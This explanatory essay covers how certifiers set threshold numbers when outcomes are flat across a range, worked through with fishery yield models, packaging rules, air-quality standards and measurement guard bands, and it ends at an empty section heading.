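# Setting certification thresholds when outcomes barely depend on the exact number

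## What it means for outcomes to be flat across a range

In certification, one body, the certifier, checks another party against a written requirement and grants or withholds approval. The requirement usually includes a number, such as the pass mark of an exam or the highest permitted reading on an emissions test. Certifiers often have to set that number within a range where moving it hardly changes the outcome they care about, even though it changes who passes. They then have to decide how to word the requirement and where to put the number, and consider what the certified parties will do once they know the number.

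A certifier that awards a sustainability label to fisheries wants each labelled stock (the population of fish that a fishery draws on) to keep producing a large catch for decades. It can't observe future catches, so it sets a minimum for the stock's current weight, which scientists can estimate, as a percentage of what the stock would weigh without fishing. In the standard textbook model, a stock held at 40% gives 96% of the catch that it would give at 50%. But a fishery whose stock is at 42% would keep its label if the minimum were 40% and lose it if the minimum were 50%.

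In this case, the measured quantity, which the certifier measures and sets a requirement on, is stock size. The outcome, which is what the certifier cares about, is the long-term catch. The flat range is the set of values of the measured quantity over which the outcome stays within a stated small distance of its best level, and somebody has to choose that distance. In *Pretty Good Yield and exploited fishes* (2010), the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn chose 20%, so any sustainable catch of at least 80% of the maximum is good enough, and stocks generally give that much at anywhere from 20% to 50% of their unfished size.

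### Yield and stock size in the simplest model

Maximum sustainable yield (MSY) is the largest average catch that a stock can give in the long term under existing environmental conditions. FMSY is the fishing pressure that eventually produces this catch, and BMSY is the resulting average stock size. In *Maximum Sustainable Yield*, Tsikliras and Froese (2019) credit the usual formula to Milner Schaefer, who applied the logistic curve of population growth to fish in 1954.

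Write B for the weight of the stock, K for its weight without fishing and r for its fastest possible growth rate. In Schaefer's model the stock adds a surplus each year of

Y = rB(1 − B/K).

A fleet that removes exactly this surplus leaves the stock unchanged, so Y is also the catch that the fleet can repeat every year. Y is zero at B = 0, where there are no fish, and at B = K, where the population has stopped growing. It reaches its maximum, rK/4, at B = K/2. This maximum is called MSY, and the stock size that produces it is called BMSY.

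Dividing Y by MSY removes r from the formula and gives the yield as a share of MSY, 4x(1 − x), where x is the stock size as a share of the unfished stock. If d is the stock's distance from BMSY as a fraction of BMSY, then x = ½(1 + d) and the yield share becomes (1 + d)(1 − d), or 1 − d². The share of yield lost, e, is therefore d², so a certifier willing to lose a share e can let the stock differ from BMSY by a fraction √e of BMSY.

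| Yield given up | Permitted deviation from BMSY | Stock size, as a share of unfished |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 45% to 55% |
| 5% | 22% | 39% to 61% |
| 10% | 32% | 34% to 66% |
| 20% | 45% | 28% to 72% |

The same rule holds for fishing pressure. Fishing at half of FMSY is a deviation of 50%, so the model predicts a loss of 25%. Hilborn et al. (2012) cite a loss of 20% from Hilborn's earlier work, which is close for so crude a formula. Hilborn writes in *A quick explanation of overfished, fully fished, and overfishing* that a harvest rate slightly above FMSY may reduce yield very little, although it counts as overfishing by definition. Tsikliras and Froese quote the biologist Michael Graham, who argued in 1935, before the formula existed, that a lower fishing rate would give just as large a yield once the stock had adjusted to it.

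At lower stock sizes, the curve is steep. According to Branch et al. (2011), the governments of the United States and Australia define a stock as overexploited when it is below half of BMSY, and scientists define one as collapsed when it is below 10% of its unfished size. In Schaefer's model, the sustainable yield is 75% of MSY at the first threshold and 36% at the second.

### Why near-optimal choices are usually plentiful

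This reasoning is mostly not specific to fish. The slope is zero at the top of any smooth curve, because otherwise a small step in one direction would lead higher. The loss from a small step h away from the top is therefore roughly ½ch², where c measures how sharply the curve bends at its peak, so halving the step cuts the loss to a quarter. A large c can make the flat range very narrow in practice. The reasoning fails where the best value sits at a corner or a cliff, as when a lorry gains from carrying a taller load until the load is tall enough to hit a bridge.

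Pannell (2006), in *Thinking like an economist 24*, gives the example of spreading lime on acidic wheat fields in Western Australia. Profit peaks at 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes gives a profit within 5% of the peak. A farmer can go a third below the best rate or well over half above it, which is much more room than the 22% in the fishery model. In reply to a reader, Pannell explained that near the optimum, the cost of extra lime and the revenue it adds roughly cancel.

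A certifier's requirement is a cutoff on a scale. In *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, the decision analysts von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973) calculated how much a misplaced cutoff reduces earnings in psychology experiments. In one example, a person sees two objects, says which is brighter, and earns a cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The person answers "the first" whenever their confidence that the first object is brighter exceeds a cutoff p. If every level of confidence is equally likely, the expected earnings per trial are ½ + p − p² cents, which peak at ¾ of a cent when the cutoff is ½. Moving the cutoff to ¼ or ¾ reduces earnings by only about 8%, and picking a new cutoff at random on every trial reduces them by less than 12%.

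These percentages understate the loss from a poor cutoff, though. A person who ignores the objects and always gives the same answer still earns half a cent, so judgement adds only a quarter of a cent, and a cutoff at ¼ loses a quarter of that. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recognized this problem and suggested measuring losses against the attainable range instead of the total. Anyone who calls an outcome flat therefore needs to say what the loss is a percentage of.

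Economists and psychologists have drawn rather different conclusions about what follows if outcomes really are flat. In Pannell's *Flat Earth Economics* (2006), the main consequences are a wide margin for error and the freedom to pursue aims that the payoff calculation leaves out, which for a farmer might be lower risk or keeping cash in hand. Pannell adds in *New knowledge or new technology* that research which only fine-tunes a choice tends to be worth little, since a farmer who is already close to the best choice gains almost nothing by learning exactly what it is. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986), a forecasting paper, treats the insensitivity as convenient because, if rival prediction models perform about equally well, the user can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to run.

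Von Winterfeldt and Edwards concluded that getting probabilities and payoffs exactly right is unimportant, a disconcerting result for professional decision analysts. But they pointed out that 1% of a very large stake is still a large sum. A flat curve also makes the best choice hard to find, because quite different choices produce similar results.

None of these works suggests that any number will do. Pannell stresses that two to four tonnes of lime is far better than none. Flatness means that the choice within the range has little effect on the payoff on the graph, but somebody still has to know roughly where the range lies.

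### Three situations that resemble flatness

People also say that a threshold's exact value hardly matters in situations where the outcome is not flat at all.

Sometimes almost no candidates score near the pass mark. Suppose 1,000 people take a forklift test with 100 questions, and 990 of them score either above 85 or below 50. Moving the pass mark from 65 to 70 changes the result for perhaps two people. That small number reflects how this year's candidates scored, and it doesn't show whether drivers who score 65 have more accidents than drivers who score 70. They might have twice as many. If a new training course produced many candidates with scores in the sixties, the choice of pass mark would matter a great deal.

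Fast growth can also make outcomes less sensitive to the exact threshold. Suppose a city requires parcel companies to register once they deliver a million parcels a year, and a typical company doubles its volume every six months. Raising the threshold to two million delays registration by six months, and raising it to four million delays it by a year. In general, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between the old threshold and the new one. A growing company still registers soon under a higher threshold, but it may do a lot of harm in the meantime, and a company that stops growing at 1.5 million parcels a year never has to register.

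Noisy data are probably the easiest to mistake for flatness, because a study seems to support the conclusion. Suppose a regulator compares two staffing rules for nurseries, with 200 children under each, and the true yearly injury rates are 4% under the stricter rule and 6% under the laxer one. The laxer rule causes 50% more injuries, but with groups of this size the margin of error on the difference is about four percentage points either way, so the study will most likely report no significant difference. To show that the outcome is flat, the regulator would need enough data to rule out any difference larger than the stated small distance, which takes far more than 400 children.

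### The argument and its premises

When the outcome on the graph is flat across a range, it does not matter for that outcome which number in the range the certifier picks, provided the measured quantity actually equals the chosen number. Four further things must be true for a certifier to act on the argument that the choice does not matter.

Yield can be similar across a range of stock sizes while other outcomes differ widely. In Schaefer's model, a stock at 28% of its unfished size and a stock at 72% both yield 80% of the maximum sustainable yield. Keeping the stock at the lower size takes about 2.6 times as much fishing, because fish are scarcer and each day at sea brings in fewer. Tsikliras and Froese assume that costs rise roughly in line with effort, which means profit peaks at a lower effort than catch does. Fishing also harms other species, because gear catches hardy and vulnerable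 ones together. Hilborn et al. report that as many as 30% of marine fishes may collapse at harvest rates that maximise the sustainable yield of the whole ecosystem.

Stability can also change sharply across a range where the yield is flat. Suppose a manager fixes the annual catch at exactly MSY and a bad year leaves the stock at 40% of its unfished size. The stock now produces 96% of MSY, but the boats still take 100%. It shrinks, produces even less the next year, and shrinks faster. The 4% loss in the yield formula applies only if the fleet reduces its catch to match. QuantEcon's *Fishery Management*, a lecture for economics students, lists the Peruvian anchovy in the 1970s and the Newfoundland cod in 1992 among the fisheries that collapsed under MSY-based management. It also shows how easily random shocks cause a collapse in the model.

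The certifier also has to know which curve applies, and Schaefer's is only one candidate. Tsikliras and Froese describe a rival by William Fox, from 1970, whose peak lies at 37% of unfished size instead of 50%. Near the peak, choosing the wrong curve reduces yield only slightly. A certifier who aims for 50% when Fox is right still gets 94% of MSY, and one who aims for 37% when Schaefer is right gets 93%. This is Pannell's point about fine-tuning. But at 20% of unfished size, the yield is 87% of MSY on Fox's curve and 64% on Schaefer's, so whether 20% belongs in the flat range depends on which curve is right. The data to settle this tend to arrive late. One criticism of MSY that Tsikliras and Froese collect is that scientists cannot locate the peak until a fleet has fished well past it.

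Measurement also has to be accurate enough for the part of the range where the number sits, because the same error changes the outcome much more near the edge of a flat range than in its middle. If assessors overestimate a stock by ten percentage points, a reported 50% is really 40%, and the yield is 96% of MSY instead of 100%. At a reported 30%, the same error reduces the yield from 84% to 64%. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2016) therefore advise managers to set both targets and limits more conservatively as uncertainty grows, and to move the target further from the limit, the value beyond which serious harm becomes likely.

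Finally, the certified parties must not change their behaviour in response to the threshold. If the minimum is 30% and the labelled stocks stand at 45%, fleets have a reason to fish them down to 31%, because they gain a one-off extra catch and the label is worth just as much to them. The long-term yield would then fall from 99% to 86% of MSY, and the stocks would be on the steeper part of the curve, where the next assessment error or bad year would reduce the yield most.

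## Fixed thresholds, midpoint targets, ranges and graded scores

A certifier that knows roughly where the flat range lies still has to turn it into a requirement that an auditor can check. Suppose the fishery certifier is content with any stock between 40% and 60% of its unfished size, which in Schaefer's model yields at least 96% of MSY. It can write the requirement in four ways:

- A fixed threshold is a single pass/fail value that a party must meet at each assessment, such as a stock of at least 40%. The auditor compares one reading with one number.
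- A midpoint target is a value at or near the centre of the flat range that performance should match on average, in this case 50%. The auditor averages several years of readings, so the certifier also has to state how many years count and how far the average may lie from 50%.
- A range requirement passes any value between a lower and an upper bound. The auditor checks whether the reading lies between 40% and 60%. If there are several readings, the certifier has to say how many may fall outside.
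- A graded score changes gradually with the measured quantity instead of jumping at one value. The auditor works out the party's position on a scale, and the certifier ties something to that position, such as a fee or a published rating.

The same number can therefore be part of very different requirements. EPA's *NAAQS Table* lists the US standards for outdoor air, with separate columns for the level, the averaging time and the "form", which is the statistic that must meet the level. For lead, no three-month average may exceed 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre. For ozone, the level of 0.070 parts per million applies to the fourth-highest daily reading of the year, averaged over three years, so the three worst days of each year don't count.

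### Limits and targets

A number can mark a danger to avoid or a state to aim for. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement, a treaty on stocks that straddle national boundaries or migrate long distances, distinguishes the two (Centre for International Law, *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, 1995). Limits mark the boundaries of biologically safe fishing, while targets serve the managers' objectives. Managers must keep the risk of exceeding a limit "very low" and ensure that targets "are not exceeded on average".

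Pew paraphrases the wording on targets as a duty to achieve them on average. This is slightly different, because a fleet that fishes at half its target pressure has not exceeded the target but has not achieved it.

Auditors need different evidence for targets and limits. One year on the wrong side of a target means little, because the requirement applies to the average. One year beyond a limit is serious, but a clean record doesn't prove that the risk is low. A stock with a 5% chance of breaching its limit each year has a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a breach. The auditor therefore has to estimate the risk, usually with a model of the stock, as well as look at the record.

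People also disagree about which numbers are limits. The treaty makes FMSY a minimum standard for limits on fishing pressure. But FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, reports that scientists at ICCAT, the body that manages Atlantic tuna, noticed a possible conflict with their own convention, which implies that FMSY is the target. A fleet that aims at FMSY will exceed it about half the time, so a fleet that must rarely exceed FMSY has to aim well below it.

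Fleets lose little catch by aiming below FMSY. Pew cites a finding that fishing at 75% of FMSY gives at least 94% of MSY and leaves the stock 25% to 31% above BMSY, and Schaefer's model also predicts a yield of 94%. Supporters of FMSY as a target reply that fishing at FMSY does not cause the serious or irreversible harm that the word "limit" implies, and that stock assessments are too uncertain for such a strict limit. They are probably right that "limit" overstates the harm. But because fishing below FMSY gives up so little yield, the uncertainty seems a better reason to fish below it than to aim for it.

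### What each form accepts when performance varies

No manager can hold a stock at exactly the chosen size. Suppose its size varies from year to year around the target, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In about two-thirds of years, the size is then within one standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the target.

The table compares managers who aim at 50%, 44% and 40%, with a standard deviation of either 10 or 5 percentage points. The fixed threshold is a minimum of 40%, and the range is 40% to 60%. The midpoint target requires a ten-year average between 45% and 55%. The graded score is the long-run average yield that Schaefer's model predicts, as a percentage of MSY. For simplicity, each year is independent of the last. In real stocks, good and bad years affect the years that follow, so averages take longer to settle.

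| Aim | Standard deviation | Chance of passing fixed minimum | Chance of passing midpoint target | Chance of passing range | Average graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 84% | 89% | 68% | 96 |
| 44% | 10 | 66% | 38% | 60% | 95 |
| 40% | 10 | 50% | 6% | 48% | 92 |
| 50% | 5 | 98% | over 99% | 95% | 99 |
| 44% | 5 | 79% | 26% | 79% | 98 |
| 40% | 5 | 50% | under 1% | 50% | 95 |

The predicted yield ranges only from 92 to 99, while the chance of passing the midpoint target ranges from almost zero to almost certain. A steady stock held around 44% yields more than an erratic one held around 50%, but the steady stock usually fails the midpoint target and the erratic one usually passes, because averaging removes most of the variation before the auditor sees the result. In Schaefer's model, variation reduces yield just as a misplaced aim does. The share of yield lost is 4(m² + s²),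 where m is the distance between the aim and 50% and s is the standard deviation, both written as fractions of the unfished stock.

The range column shows when it is worth aiming at the middle. Moving the aim from 44% to 50% increases the share of years in which the stock stays in range by about 8 percentage points when the standard deviation is 10, 17 points when it is 5, and 2 points when it is 2. With a standard deviation of 1, a manager can aim anywhere from 42% to 58% and keep the stock in range at least 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, the aim must be between 49% and 51% to achieve that.

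So a midpoint target adds little when variation is small relative to the width of the range. It helps more as variation grows, but only up to a point. With a standard deviation of 20, the stock is in range 38% of the time if the manager aims at 50% and 37% if the manager aims at 44%. When variation is this large, no choice of target will help much, so the manager needs to reduce the variation.

Manufacturers make the same comparison when they check whether a machine can meet a specification. *What is Process Capability?*, from the handbook of the US standards institute NIST, divides the width of the permitted range by six standard deviations. If this ratio is 1 and the process is centred, about 0.27% of the output falls outside the range. In the handbook's example, the range runs from 8 to 20 and the standard deviation is 2, so the ratio is 1. But the process averages 16 instead of the midpoint,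 14, and about 2.3% of the output falls outside. NIST advises reducing the variation, centring the process, or both. In the fishery, the ratio is 0.33 with a standard deviation of 10 and 0.67 with a standard deviation of 5.

### The case for and against each form

A fixed threshold is easy to enforce, and parties can easily tell whether they meet it. Lawyers have long debated a related choice, between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) defines rules as laws that get their content before people act, and standards as laws that get it afterwards, when a judge or official applies them. "Keep the stock above 40%" is a rule, and "keep the stock healthy" is a standard. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out in advance what it requires.

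This argument favours stating a number in advance, but it doesn't by itself favour a fixed threshold. Kaplow (2012) explains in *General Characteristics of Rules* that when a law's content is set is a separate question from how precise it is. A midpoint target with a stated period and tolerance is also a rule, though a more complicated one. With a fixed threshold, the certifier needs only one reading to decide, which saves money if it has hundreds of parties to audit.

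But a single reading depends partly on chance. The manager who aims at 44% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points fails the 40% minimum in about a third of years without changing anything. If a certifier used the 50% midpoint as the minimum instead, a manager who aimed at 50% would fail half the time, however steady the stock was. To pass in 95% of years with the same standard deviation, the manager would have to aim at about 66%, which is outside the flat range, and the average yield would fall from 96% to 85% of MSY.

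Midpoint targets avoid this, because years below 50% are acceptable if years above it balance them. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies fisheries, accepts a stock that is "fluctuating around" a level consistent with MSY. Aiming at the centre is also the most robust choice when the exact edges are unknown, as long as errors on either side are equally harmful and the measurements are sound. Doctors also aim for the middle of a range when they adjust a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. However, an average takes years to collect and can hide both an erratic record and a recent decline.

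Range requirements let the people who know the local conditions choose their own target. One fleet might prefer a stock near 57%, where fish are easier to catch, and another might accept 43% to keep more boats working. This freedom is only useful to managers who can keep the stock close to their target. If the certifier requires five annual readings to all lie between 40% and 60%, a manager who aims at 50% with a standard deviation of 5 has a 79% chance of passing. With a standard deviation of 10 the chance is 15%, so the certifier would reject most stocks that vary this much, even if their managers aimed at the midpoint.

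With a graded score, every small improvement earns some credit, and a party just below a cutoff has no special reason to manipulate its reading. Fisheries managers already use graded rules to set catches. Pew describes rules that steadily lower the permitted fishing pressure as a stock falls from its target towards its limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A fishery decision-making framework incorporating the precautionary approach* uses a coarser scale of critical, cautious and healthy zones, with the limit between critical and cautious.

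But a certifier that uses graded scores has to defend the whole scale, not just one number. If the score follows the yield, it barely changes within the flat range, and a steeper scale would reward differences that hardly affect the outcome. A supermarket also needs to know whether it can put the label on the packet, so somebody still has to choose a passing score, which is a fixed threshold.

### When a good average hides dangerous readings

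Suppose a stock averages 50% of its unfished size, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and its ability to recover is in doubt below 20%. It falls below 20% in about 7% of years. Over a long enough record, it would still meet the midpoint target. It passes the 40% minimum in 69% of years, so an auditor who visits every five years will probably see a passing year. Its graded score averages 84 because many good years outweigh a few terrible ones. It fails the range requirement most often, in 62% of years, but that requirement treats a stock at 39% and a stock at 10% as equally bad.

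European regulators faced a similar problem with packaged food, since a packer can fill bags correctly on average and still sell some that are nearly empty. EUR-Lex's *Council Directive of 20 January 1976 on the approximation of the laws* (1976) therefore sets three requirements for the ℮-mark, which packers place next to the stated quantity to guarantee compliance. For 500-gram bags of rice, the average must be at least 500 grams. Only a small share may be more than 15 grams short, generally no more than 2.5% according to Pembrokeshire County Council's *Packaged goods*. No bag more than 30 grams short may carry the mark.

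An inspector checks the average and the individual bags separately, and a batch has to pass both checks. The inspector weighs 50 bags from a batch of 1,000 and counts those more than 15 grams short. The batch passes this check if there are two or fewer and fails if there are five or more. If there are three or four, the inspector weighs another 50 and rejects the batch if the total reaches seven. The check on the average also uses 50 bags, and it allows the sample average to be slightly below 500 grams because the sample may be lighter than the batch by chance.

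The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Directive on the approximation of the laws* (1973) explains why the regulators didn't adopt some countries' rule that every package must contain the stated quantity. The Commission doubted that this rule was simpler, because inspectors would still have to allow for the accuracy of the filling equipment and use statistics. It also argued that shoppers buy the same product several times a year, so an overfull package makes up for a short one. Limits on individual shortages would force packers either to reduce the variation or to raise the average. For the rice, a packer whose bags have a standard deviation of 7 grams can aim at 500 grams, but one with a standard deviation of 10 grams has to aim at about 505.

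The argument about shoppers depends on the same person receiving both the short packages and the overfull ones. It doesn't apply to surgery, where one patient's good result doesn't help another, or to a fish stock that may never recover from its worst year. Certification in cases like these has to rely more on the limit.

How the certifier writes the limit also matters. The American standard for fine particles in the air combines an annual average of 9 micrograms per cubic metre with a daily level of 35, but EPA applies the daily level to the 98th percentile. The daily level therefore limits how often bad days happen, but pollution on roughly the seven worst days of the year can exceed 35 by any amount, provided the annual average stays low enough. The ℮-mark's 30-gram rule, by contrast, limits the size of the worst shortages.

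For the erratic fish stock, a certifier could keep the midpoint target, add a lower limit of 20%, and define the "very low" risk of falling below it, which the treaty doesn't quantify, as 1% a year. The manager could meet the limit by raising the average stock to about 67%, but this would reduce the average yield to 73% of MSY and miss the midpoint target. The manager could instead keep the average at 50% and reduce the standard deviation from 20 to 13, which would raise the yield from 84% to 93%. Some of the variation is natural and can't be controlled, but cutting catches promptly when the stock starts to fall would reduce the total.

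## Where to place the number inside a flat range

The certifier has to choose a number whatever form the requirement takes. The catch hardly changes when a stock is between 40% and 60% of its unfished size, so catch is a weak reason to prefer 45% to 55%. Stronger reasons come from factors the yield curve leaves out, such as the cost of fishing, the harm done when a stock leaves the range, and errors in the assessments.

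### Letting another outcome decide

Suppose the maximum catch is worth £100 million a year and costs £50 million to take, and that both the cost and the number of crew are proportional to the amount of fishing. Schaefer's model then gives these figures:

| Stock size | Value of catch | Cost of fishing | Profit | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | £96m | £60m | £36m | 1,200 |
| 50% | £100m | £50m | £50m | 1,000 |
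| 60% | £96m | £40m | £56m | 800 |

The catch is the same at 40% and 60%, but profit is more than 50% higher at 60%. This suggests that when the main outcome is flat across a range and another outcome is not, the certifier should choose the value in the range that is best for the other outcome. Here, that value is 60%. Profit peaks at a stock size of 62.5%, but it is only £0.25 million higher there.

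The rule works because the main outcome changes slowly near its peak. Suppose that moving a distance h from the peak lowers the main outcome by ½ch² and improves the other by sh, measured in the same units. The net gain is largest at h = s/c, where the other outcome gains s²/c and the main outcome loses half as much. In the example, moving from 50% to 62.5% reduces the catch by £6.25 million and costs by £12.5 million.

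But the rule can also move the number too far. If the same catch cost only £5 million to take, moving from 50% to 60% would save £1 million in costs and lose £4 million of catch. Profit would peak at about 51%. The other outcome should therefore determine the number only if its variation across the range is worth more than the small loss in the main outcome that the certifier agreed to ignore.

The rule also can't settle the choice when two other outcomes conflict. Suppose the local government wants to keep crews employed, which requires more fishing and therefore a smaller stock. Moving from 40% to 50% adds £14 million of profit and removes 200 jobs, or £70,000 per job. Moving from 50% to 60% adds only £6 million for another 200 jobs, or £30,000 per job. The best stock is 45% for someone who would give up £70,000 of profit a year to keep one job, 50% at £50,000, and 55% at £30,000. The choice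 depends entirely on how much a job is valued, which can't be read from the yield curve.

A certifier of sustainable fishing has no special authority to decide how much another outcome should count when choosing a number within the range. If the conflict is between a fleet's owners and its crews, the certifier can require only that the fishery stay within the range and let them settle on the exact number. The certifier has more reason to choose the number itself when the other outcome affects people outside the fishery or is part of what the label promises. For instance, a larger stock is usually further from collapse, and buyers who pay extra for a sustainability label presumably care about that.

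### When one side of the range is worse than the other

If a manager aims for 50% and the stock varies around that level with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the stock will fall below 40% in about 16% of years and rise above 60% equally often. If both misses are equally harmful, 50% is the best target. But a stock below the range may struggle to recover, while a stock above it only means that the fleet could have caught more.

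Suppose each percentage point below the range costs k₁, and each point above it costs k₂. Raising the aim slightly makes every year below the range a little less bad and every year above it a little worse. The manager should keep raising the aim until these two effects balance, which happens when

k₁ × (chance of falling below the range) = k₂ × (chance of exceeding it).

If k₁ is five times k₂, the best aim is about 55%. The stock then falls below 40% in about 6% of years and exceeds 60% in about 32%, so overshooting is five times as likely as undershooting. The average loss is about 31% lower than with an aim of 50%.

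The best aim also depends on how much the stock varies:

| How much worse a point below is than a point above | Standard deviation 5 | Standard deviation 10 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| Five times | 52% | 55% | 64% |
| Ten times | 52% | 57% | 70% |

A steady stock rarely leaves the range, so its manager can aim near the middle even if one side is much more dangerous. With a standard deviation of 20, the best target can be outside the range, which is another reason to reduce the variation.

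Nobody is likely to know the ratio of the two costs precisely, but a rough estimate is good enough. If the true ratio is 5 and the standard deviation is 10, a manager who assumes a ratio of 2.5 will aim at 53%, and one who assumes 10 will aim at 57%. Either way, the average loss is 7% or 8% above the minimum. A manager who treats the costs as equal and aims at 50%, the midpoint of the flat range, has an average loss 45% above the minimum.

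The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to distance from the range. If a stock at 20% is far more than twice as badly off as a stock at 30%, the best aim is higher than the value in the table. The certifier could also add a separate lower limit, as the ℮-mark does for packages.

### Guard bands and measurement error

So far, we have assumed that the certifier knows the true size of the stock. In practice it has only an estimate, so it may pass a party whose true value breaks the requirement (false acceptance) or fail one whose true value meets it (false rejection). *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from OIML, the international body for legal metrology (the use of measurement in law and trade), calls the probability of false acceptance the "consumer's risk" and the probability of false rejection the "producer's risk", after the people who often bear the consequences.

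If the certifier compares the estimate directly with the requirement, a party whose estimate exactly equals the requirement has a 50% chance of actually failing it. The usual remedy is a guard band, a margin between the true requirement and the value used for acceptance. With a minimum of 40% and a guard band of 10 percentage points, the certifier passes only stocks estimated at 50% or more.

Metrologists usually set the width of the guard band from the expanded uncertainty, U, which is roughly twice the standard deviation of the measurement error. The true value lies within U of the estimate about 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, it is equally likely to be more than U above the estimate or more than U below it. Only one direction can cause a false acceptance, so a guard band of width U keeps the risk at or below 2.5%. The risk is highest for an estimate exactly at the acceptance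 value and falls as the estimate moves further inside. OIML gives a maximum of 2.3% because exactly two standard deviations cover slightly more than 95% of a normal distribution.

Other widths are possible. The false acceptance risks in the table come from ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), which the worldwide association of laboratory accreditation bodies wrote for testing laboratories. The table applies these risks to a minimum stock of 40%, where the assessment error has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so U is 10.

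| Guard band | Estimate needed to pass | Highest risk of false acceptance | Chance that a stock truly at 45% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| 0.83 U | 48.3% | 5% | 25% |
| U | 50% | 2.5% | 16% |
| 1.5 U | 55% | 0.16% | 2% |

The stock in the last column comfortably meets the requirement, but a guard band of width U makes it fail 84% of the time. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a joint committee on measurement guidance, ILAC was planning to publish revised guidelines by the end of 2026, so these recommendations may change.

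The percentages in the third column apply to a single party whose estimate equals the acceptance value. A certifier could instead control the average risk across everyone it assesses, which is a much weaker guarantee. ILAC warns that an instrument can pass under a rule with an average risk of 2% and still have nearly a 50% chance of being outside its limits.

OIML calculates the average risk for a factory that makes precision resistors. About 10 in every 100 fall outside the permitted range, so the factory tests them all and adds a guard band of a quarter of U at each end. Of the 90 good resistors, 83 pass and 7 fail. Of the 10 bad ones, 9 fail and 1 passes. The share of bad resistors among those sold falls from 10% to about 1%, but 44% of the rejected resistors are good.

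Guard bands don't help if the errors are all in the same direction. OIML assumes that the people taking the measurements have corrected for every significant bias they know about. If stock assessors overestimate every stock by ten points and nobody has noticed, a ten-point guard band only cancels the bias and leaves no margin for random error.

### Who pays for the guard band

A wider guard band always reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection. In OIML's example of a ball-bearing factory, the manufacturer wants no more than 0.1% of its output to be faulty bearings that pass inspection. Without any inspection, the figure would be 4.2%. Meeting the target means rejecting good bearings that make up about 7.5% of the output. OIML calls the choice between the two risks "a business or policy decision".

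For a fishery label, adding the band excludes fisheries that meet the requirement but can't prove it, especially those with poor data, because a larger uncertainty means a wider band. Without the band, some fisheries that don't meet the requirement get the label, which harms fish stocks and the shoppers who pay for the fish. ILAC points out that the customer who asks a laboratory for a pass or fail verdict chooses the decision rule, and therefore accepts the risk. In certification, the certifier usually chooses the rule, but other people are affected by the mistakes.

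Some authorities put the guard band on the other side of the requirement. OIML gives the example of police who enforce a speed limit of 100 km/h with a radar whose standard uncertainty is 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more. This lets some speeding drivers go, which seems right when the alternative is to punish innocent ones. A certifier that is about to withdraw a label from an established fishery might reason the same way, even if it demands stronger evidence from new applicants.

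Better measurement is the way to reduce both risks at once. In one of OIML's examples with no guard band, making the measurements five times as precise reduces false acceptance from about 0.1% to 0.04% and false rejection from about 1.5% to 0.07%. Regulators sometimes require precise measurement instead of adding a guard band. Under one rule for verifying measuring instruments, U can be no more than a third of the largest permitted error. If a fishery certifier applied the same rule to a range of 40% to 60%, U could be no more than about 3.3 percentage points.

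When measurement is poor, fisheries have to aim for the midpoint of even a wide range. OIML calculates that if the standard uncertainty is a quarter of the range's width, only estimates in the central 10% of the range give 95% confidence that the true value is inside it. For a range of 40% to 60% and a standard uncertainty of 5 points, the estimate must be between about 49% and 51%.

The case for a guard band assumes that falling below the requirement does harm. If the certifier sets its minimum at 40% and mistakenly passes a stock at 38%, the yield in Schaefer's model is 94% of MSY instead of 96%. A guard band would prevent this minor mistake but cause many good fisheries to fail. The margin is more useful above a value where outcomes do get worse. If recovery is in doubt below 20% and U is 10 points, an estimate of 30% is already one full guard band above that value, and a minimum of 40%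 is two above it.

### Unknown edges and stacked margins

The certifier may also be unsure where the dangerous values begin. At 20% of unfished size, for example, yield is much lower on Schaefer's curve than on Fox's, so a certifier that doesn't know which is right has a good reason to keep its minimum well above 20%. The higher minimum reduces yield only slightly, because the curve is flat on the safe side, while a minimum set too low could reduce it much more. AI developers reason similarly when they put strict safeguards on a model because they can't rule out that it is dangerous.

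By this argument, the number should be in the middle of the range if both edges are equally uncertain, and further from the less certain edge if they are not. Suppose the best estimates of the edges are 40% and 60%, with standard deviations of 6 and 2 percentage points. A target of 55% is then 2.5 standard deviations from each edge, whereas a target of 50% is five from the upper edge but less than two from the lower one.

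The problem is that several people may each add a safety margin. Suppose the best estimate of the danger point is 20%, and three things are uncertain: the position of that point, the assessment of the stock, and how far the stock will move before the next assessment. Each has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A biologist adds 10 points for the first, an assessor 10 for the second, and a certifier 10 for the third, which raises the minimum to 50%.

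If the three errors are independent, they will rarely all be bad at once. Their combined standard deviation is √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7 points, so a single margin of two standard deviations gives a minimum of about 37%. A stock estimated at that minimum has about a 2.3% chance of being below the danger point. Stacking the margins reduces that chance to about 0.03%, but also excludes every fishery with an estimate between 37% and 50%.

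Critics of stacked margins would say that these fisheries lose the label for almost no benefit. If a collapse would be permanent, a certifier might reasonably want a risk of 0.03%, but it should choose that figure deliberately rather than reach it because three people each added ten points. The critics' arithmetic also depends on the errors being independent. If one faulty model produced both the danger point and the stock estimate, the errors might reinforce each other, which could justify adding the margins in full. They might also cancel out, and then even 37% would be too strict.

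A certifier that borrows a number should therefore check whether it already includes a margin. ILAC notes that the limits in published standards often include a guard band, which makes another one unnecessary. The World Anti-Doping Agency states the threshold for a substance and the guard band separately, then adds them to get the decision limit. It calculates the guard band from the largest uncertainty that it accepts from a laboratory. The limit is the same whichever laboratory tests the sample, and anyone can see how much of it is margin.

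### Round and familiar numbers

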